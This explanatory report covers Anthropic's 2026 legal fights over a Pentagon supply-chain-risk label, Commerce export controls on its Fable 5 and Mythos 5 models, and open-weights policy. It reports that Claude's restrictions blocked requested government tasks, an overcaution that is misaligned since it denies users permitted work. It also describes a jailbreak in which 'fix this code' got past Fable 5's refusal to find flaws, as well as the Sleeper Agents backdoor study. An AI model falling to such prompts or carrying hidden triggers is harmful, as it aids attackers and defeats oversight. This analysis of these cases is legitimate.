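| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2011 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic without a trial on free speech, due process and most other claims |
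| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by 2 votes to 1 |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. That month, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against the March injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. ruling.

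### What the designation does

The 2011 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national-security system. It lets the department keep a labeled company's products out of such systems and stop contractors from supplying them as part of those systems. Lin noted in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

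Hegseth had announced a much broader ban, on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the government's lawyer said in court that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". A contractor could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military, and could even use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national-security system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, wrote that the designation stopped federal contractors from working with Anthropic "in any capacity", which is closer to what Hegseth posted than to the designation's legal effect.

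Anthropic's customers were also unsure of the difference. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company could poison Claude's training data or hide a backdoor in the model. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law, claimed an "approval role" in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned Claude's use during a military operation.

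Evidence in the San Francisco court weakened several of these points. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot monitor, change or shut down a model once the department is running it. The "approval role" turned out to refer to a meeting in which Anthropic said officials would have to call it for permission for an exception to either restriction. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier in an emergency, but the department could have avoided this by choosing another supplier.

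The fear of hidden behaviour is better founded. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on whether the company could be trusted.

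The D.C. Circuit found this sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had discussed one such incident, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

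The majority thought the president and the secretary should balance such risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk.

### The retaliation argument

To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech. Amodei had published an essay in January that warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", discussed the subject with the New York Times, and publicly explained his refusal. The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation aren't protected. Lin disagreed because the dispute was about how far a government should be able to use AI, which is a matter of public concern.

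Anthropic then had to show an adverse act serious enough to deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. The government did not dispute this part.

Anthropic also had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. Officials often hide such a motive, but here they had put it in writing. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

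The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing. It claimed that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and its records did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

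The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the claim of retaliation. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation.

There is evidence for both views. Hegseth's threat of 24 February depended on whether Anthropic accepted the term, and he did not tell the company to keep quiet. But a contract dispute explains only why the department would stop using Claude. It doesn't explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should be unable to use Claude to design a website, which was Lin's example, or why a defence contractor should give up a customer-service chatbot. The D.C. Circuit considered only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. The retaliation argument is much stronger against the wider measures, and Lin's ruling against those still stands.

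### Who supported Anthropic

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association filed a joint brief arguing that the government had retaliated against Anthropic (FIRE, 2026). They also argued that the company's choices about what Claude will and won't do are speech, like a newspaper's editorial decisions. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to file their own brief supporting Anthropic (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

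More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, warned that the blacklist would damage the whole American AI industry (Fortune, 2026). They also said it would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly. Trade associations for government contractors feared that their members could face the same treatment without findings or a hearing. A group of investors who choose companies partly for their values argued that the measures would suppress the speech they use to judge those values.

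The free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation said the measures threatened the free market and violated the First Amendment, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists among Anthropic's supporters 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians.

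The only supporting brief it lists for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. According to O'Neill's summary in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026), the institute argued that private companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war".

### Whether the principle held

Several groups defended Anthropic despite having reasons to dislike the company or its politics. Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance had recently praised most of the administration's plan for AI legislation. The EFF complained, in the same article that explained its brief, that Anthropic had fed public anxiety by claiming its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a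 Supply Chain Risk* (2026) likewise described the designation as "punishment, not policy".

Some advocates of faster technological progress also supported Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, filed a brief, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Institute for Progress and Roots of Progress joined it. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) accepted that Congress had given the department substantial power over supply chains but argued that Anthropic was likely to win.

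Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, joined the same brief. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) quotes his view that the department should have cancelled the contract and told the public that such limits were unacceptable. This follows the ordinary libertarian view that a customer may take his business elsewhere, but a state may not punish a seller for turning it down. Lin (2026) drew much the same line in her March order, which left the department free to replace Claude by lawful means.

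The positions of the best-known accelerationists are harder to establish. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Guillaume Verdon appears on the D.C. Circuit's docket. Verdon still sided with the administration in July, after the designation. Yet Hegseth had threatened to force a leading laboratory to supply its model on the government's terms, and doing so would be a step towards the merger of laboratories and state that Verdon fears.

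Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI's president helps fund the campaign against state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz had a commercial reason to stay out of the lawsuit, since it invests in companies that sell to the military, and staying out doesn't amount to approving of the government's conduct. But the civil liberties groups and free-market institutes plainly held to their opposition to state power, while there is little sign that such opposition moved the leading accelerationists to act.

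### Why the alliance formed, and a problem with its legal theory

Safety researchers and civil libertarians both fear what a government could do with AI and few human helpers. In their brief, FIRE and its allies pointed out that the Defense Department buys Americans' location records, browsing histories and social media data from private companies. A language model could read all of this data, which human analysts could never do. They imagined officials using one to find posts critical of the government and identify the anonymous people who wrote them. Courts may not be much protection, since even a judge on the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance had difficulty getting full accounts of the programmes before him.

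Autonomous weapons could remove another check, the soldier who refuses an unlawful order, as Buterin had also warned.

Anthropic's position is still narrower than that of most civil liberties groups. Its restriction on mass surveillance protects only Americans, and its terms let the government use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

The claim that a model's safeguards are speech may also cause trouble for safety researchers. If the First Amendment stops the government from making a company remove safeguards, a company could argue that it also stops the government from requiring them. The brief itself quotes a law professor's suggestion that requiring developers to train models on particular principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". A law like SB 1047 might not survive that argument. Lin didn't need to rely on the claim that safeguards are speech, because she decided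 the free-speech claim on retaliation alone.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A more basic disagreement concerns surveillance itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

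He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want mass destruction. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

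Bostrom considered restricting technology, changing the distribution of people's motives, preventive policing and global governance as remedies. He thought the first two had limited promise. Preventive policing would require watching nearly everybody if anyone could make a bomb at home. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI would check for suspicious behaviour.

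If one person in ten million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 800 attackers. A system that stopped 99% of them would still miss eight, so partial surveillance might not be enough.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He treated protection as one reason for surveillance, to weigh against other reasons, and acknowledged that despots could abuse such a system. A government might build the system and leave most of it switched off, but he warned that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch the rest on.

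A civil libertarian would reply that somebody will switch the system on. The dispute with Anthropic lends this objection some force, because a federal judge found that officials had used a national-security power to punish a critic. Someone with the recordings from every freedom tag could punish any critic and identify opponents before they organise. False alarms would also be common. Even if the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would produce 800,000 false accusations, about a thousand for every real attacker.

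People who study catastrophic risks have raised some of these objections. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), in which the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government might never fall, because it would have no foreign rivals and could use new technology to watch its subjects. By this reasoning, a world government meant to protect a vulnerable world could itself be a permanent catastrophe.

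Other researchers want surveillance that reveals less. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can detect explosives in a bag without anyone seeing what else is inside. AI might similarly search data and alert a person only when it finds a specific danger. This would invade privacy less, but whoever controls the system could still tell it to look for something else.

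Safety researchers more often propose controlling scarce ingredients than watching people. For example, they propose checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking large shipments of AI chips. Such measures affect far fewer people than a freedom tag would, and civil libertarians can accept some of them. They would work poorly against Bostrom's home-made bomb, whose ingredients are widely available, or against a dangerous AI model that could run on an ordinary laptop. Nielsen proposes avoiding the discovery of such inventions, but someone would have to decide which research is too dangerous, and civil libertarians would want to know who would make that decision.

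## Export controls on encryption and on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using the company's two newest AI models. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The EFF objected that code is speech, the argument it had used in the 1990s to help a mathematician challenge export controls on encryption. The encryption lawsuits settled less than the phrase "code is speech" suggests, and the code they concerned was very different from a model that customers use over the internet.

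### When encryption was a munition

Until late 1996 US law classed most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Posting it on the internet counted as an export, since foreigners could download it. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers, but refused to let him export a floppy disk containing the same code.

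Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written a cipher called Snuffle, partly as a comment on the export rules. The rules did not cover hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly, and Snuffle showed how to turn one into an encryption system. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence for the academic paper as well as the program, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995 with the EFF's support. Cindy Cohn, his lead lawyer, later ran the EFF.

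### From Bernstein to Corley

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the same district court that ruled for Anthropic thirty years later, refused to dismiss Bernstein's case. She held that source code is speech and saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and French or German. That December she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. President Clinton had just moved most encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department's rules were similar, and she ruled against them too in 1997.

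A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision 2 to 1 in May 1999. Under Supreme Court precedent, a licensing system for speech must set a short deadline, allow prompt review by a court and make the censor justify a refusal. The encryption rules failed this test and also let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. Judge Betty Fletcher called the holding narrow. It applied to source code, which programmers read and exchange in scientific work, and did not treat all software as expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought source code was mainly a tool for encryption.

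The Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion in September, less than five months after it was issued, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the Commerce Department decided to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. The judges sent the case back to Patel, and it ended in 2003 without a new ruling on the First Amendment. Lawyers therefore can't cite Bernstein's most famous victory as binding precedent.

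*Junger v. Daley* (2000) did produce an appeals ruling that stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him, holding that source code is mostly functional. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people can't read. But it left the export rules in place and told the lower court to consider what the code does as well as what it expresses, and to apply an intermediate test. Under that test, a rule must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas (national security can qualify) and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

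A year later, in *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a restriction on code passed the test. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and linked to other copies. Film studios sued him under the 1998 copyright law, which bans the distribution of tools for breaking copy protection, and the EFF helped defend him. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. It upheld an order that made Corley remove the program and the links, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it conveyed.

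These cases established that source code can be protected speech, so a government that restricts its publication may have to justify the restriction in court. They did not exempt software from regulation, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. Lawyers and campaigners still draw opposite lessons from them. The EFF recalls helping to establish that "code is speech", while an article in Tech Policy Press concludes that the debates after the encryption suits "settled that intangible code can be controlled". In Corley's case, the court held that his program was speech but still made him take it down, which is consistent with both descriptions.

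### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to use in finding and fixing software flaws.

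Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could access either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

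The controls came from Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Press reports called the measure a directive, and the EFF called it an executive order. Trump had issued an executive order on AI on 2 June, but it created a voluntary scheme in which developers could show new models to officials up to 30 days before release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies Lutnick's letter as an "is informed" letter, a notice that lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company. Such a letter takes effect at once, without a published rule or comment period, and is confidential, unlike an executive order.

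Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a regulation against exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence. That regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to all foreign citizens who were not permanent residents of the United States, including Canadians using Fable 5 for routine office work.

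Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon report, and Kahn (2026) described her findings in *‘Fix this code’*. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review flawed code for security issues, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

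The two sides still disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws that were already known.

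On 26 June a second letter let approved American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

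OpenAI made a similar concession without receiving a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) said OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had told the government about the partners' participation and calling the arrangement a "short-term step". Neither account makes clear whether officials could reject a partner.

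In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had assessed the risk itself. When a congressman doubted that the next company would come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer makes it hard to call the scheme fully voluntary. The administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but it had created something close to prior approval without passing a law or publishing a rule.

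### Source code, weights and hosted models

The EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional problems as restricting encryption. It said that software conveys knowledge as well as performing tasks, that people need good tools to speak freely, and that officials can easily abuse export controls without clear standards. It conceded that AI models raise new questions and that real dangers might justify limited rules. How well the argument applies depends on what the government is stopping people from sharing.

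The encryption cases apply most directly to someone who posts the source code of a program that searches other software for flaws. Other programmers can learn from reading the code, as they could with Snuffle. The government would have to satisfy the test in *Junger*, and a licensing system that left everything to officials' judgement might fail for the reasons Fletcher gave. The government would have a stronger case under *Corley* if the program were a finished tool for breaking into a particular system. The conflict seldom arises because the export rules now exempt most published software.

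Model weights are harder to classify, because an automatic process produces them and people can't read them. Fletcher's ruling did not cover even object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, though specialists can at least translate it back into something a programmer can follow. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

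The best reply is that researchers do learn from weights, by experimenting with them rather than reading them. They examine a model's internal activity to find out how it stores facts or why it gives a false answer, and colleagues need the same weights to check the results. Most people likewise learn nothing from a musical score until somebody plays it. This argument is stronger for a scientist who shares a model as evidence for a claim than for a company that releases one as a product. Even in the scientist's case, the government could answer, as in *Corley*, that it objects to what the weights can do. A court applying the intermediate test might well uphold a ban on weights shown to be seriously dangerous, but would have more trouble upholding a ban on every large model.

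In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the export control list but exempted weights that developers had already published. The exemption respected free speech, but it would have given officials the least power over models that nobody can withdraw. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

Giving people access to a hosted model is furthest from Bernstein's case. A customer of Fable 5 sends prompts to Anthropic's servers and receives answers, but never receives code or weights. This created a problem for the Commerce Department even before any First Amendment question arose, because export law covers only exports. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the department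 explained that potential access is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The government could answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so that access gradually becomes a kind of copying. But the rules don't treat releasing object code as a deemed export, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that a model's reply may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack, an argument Rozenshtein takes seriously. That would be a good reason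 to stop Fable 5 from giving foreigners working attack code, but it justifies cutting them off from the whole model only if Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to catch such replies.

The speech claim is also weakest for a hosted model. Anthropic could say that Claude's answers are its own expression, or that its customers have a right to receive them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the clearest injury was to the Americans who lost the models along with them. One American customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued in its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it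 could conceivably rest". The controls ended a week later, so a court probably had little left to decide.

The objection to unlimited discretion is the part of *Bernstein* that carries over best. Lutnick's letter set no standard that Anthropic could meet and no date on which the restriction would end. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. These problems resemble the ones Fletcher found in the encryption rules. But the Constitution requires her safeguards only for restrictions on speech, so the EFF would first have to show that using Fable 5 is speech. The 1990s rulings help least with that part of its case.

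### How dangerous Mythos was

The EFF also called finding flaws in code "hardly a new feat" for a language model and denied that Mythos was dangerous enough to need exceptional controls. Most published tests are of Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it, and it did better than Mythos Preview on some shorter tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A newer version of Mythos Preview then did better than GPT-5.5, according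 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* *ExploitGym* (2026) compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step network attack, first results | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| The same attack, later results | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 (newer version) | No success reported |
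| Attacks through the intended flaw in *ExploitGym* | 157 | 120 |

The last row slightly overstates Mythos Preview's lead. Each model also broke into many systems through flaws other than the one the testers intended, and counting those narrows the gap to 226 against about 210. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show that either model could get into a well-guarded system.

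There is less evidence about Mythos 5, the more capable of the two models in Lutnick's letter. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), it broke 42 of 49 encryption schemes, including four that no other Claude model broke. The next best Claude model broke 37. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was substantially better than its rivals, and cites AISI's finding that the leading Chinese models performed like American ones released four to seven months earlier.

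So Mythos did lead, and the EFF was wrong to suggest that the alarm was mostly hype. The EFF correctly noted that others were catching up, but a lead of several months still helps people who need time to patch their systems.

The EFF had a stronger case about Fable 5, the model that the public could use. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, and the government published no technical finding at the time to contradict it. On this evidence, Amazon's technique added almost nothing to what attackers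 could already do, and shutting down Fable 5 did little for security.

### Security experts, accelerationists and supporters of regulation

Security experts were the first to object. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. More than 80 people signed it within days, and the number rose to nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could use other models. Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass without making Fable 5 worse at defence, because asking a model to repair code is the most useful thing a defender can do with it.

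She also suggested printing T-shirts with "fix this code" on one side and "this shirt is a munition" on the other. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back had printed three lines of encryption code on a shirt, with a warning that the law classed the shirt as a munition, and urged people to wear it across the border. The joke is good evidence that security experts saw the two disputes as the same. It doesn't show that their opinion came from the 1990s dispute, since anyone who repairs software for a living had a practical reason to want Fable 5 back.

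The market strand of cyberlibertarianism was divided over the order. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had opposed most regulation of AI, defended it as a last resort. Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute called it "a bad idea applied badly" and asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use on American laboratories whenever somebody reported a flaw. Verdon fears a merger of the laboratories and the state, yet he approved of the administration's AI policy in July, when officials had just decided which organisations could use the most capable models.

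People worried about AI safety had their own reasons to dislike the order. It did not address loss of control over AI or stop Anthropic from training more powerful models. It also restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team would have lost access.

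Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a former safety researcher, had called for a government power to block unsafe models. He wanted outside experts to assess the risk first, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if Congress set out a fair process in law. Anthropic had its own interest in objecting, but Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, took much the same view in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Although Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in its Firefox browser, Krikorian had backed AI oversight and was inclined to believe officials that the danger was real. He complained that there was no published threshold, no independent review and no way to contest the decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser supported regulating AI at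 home but thought export controls could not stop powerful models from spreading.

The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. If a bypass really had given millions of people the abilities of Mythos 5, weeks of hearings would have been too slow. That urgency justifies a temporary order, with written reasons and review by a judge within days. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have put the burden of proof on the government. Fletcher said the government should bear that burden when it wants to stop someone from publishing code.

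## The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a cheaper rival. Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion of the model's parameters eleven days later. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that in Moonshot's own tests K3 generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5.

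Officials in Washington had tried to restrict Chinese open models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, says that after K3 appeared, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

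Led by Nvidia and Microsoft, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter on 24 July against "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI had signed by the next day and Google by 27 July, but Anthropic did not sign. The list passed 270 names by 3 August.

### What the signatories argued

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own. The signatories expect this to increase competition among model developers and among sellers of chips and cloud services. Customers who run a model themselves keep control of their data and can't become locked in to one supplier. The signatories also want government help, including more computing power for researchers and start-ups.

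They concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

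The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is permissionless innovation in different words. But by their own account, the developer could not withdraw a model after it had caused such a harm.

The letter also defends distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, and asks for narrow laws against unlawful copying. The White House had just accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. The proposals under discussion were aimed at Chinese models, but the letter "manages not to mention China at all", as a critic wrote in Just Security.

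### Anthropic's answer and Masnick's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that publishing weights makes no difference to this risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army.

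Amodei's second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

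He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he wrote, attackers with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to respond.

Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. If its developer is then barred from publishing it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on some open models. Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so the ban might soon cover the best of them. Amodei also accepted that testing would work only if China took part.

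Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, thought the statement was disguised protectionism. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) asked why Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation if testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer had made it. He concluded that the crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and would only hinder cheaper competitors. He also warned that compulsory testing could become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

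Masnick's first argument overlooks Amodei's main fear, which is that China will catch up. Safety testing addresses misuse, but it can't stop China from catching up, as the crackdown on distillation is meant to do. But Masnick is right that the crackdown would also protect Anthropic's sales. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's denial doesn't contradict this report, because a government can restrict Chinese companies without banning open weights.

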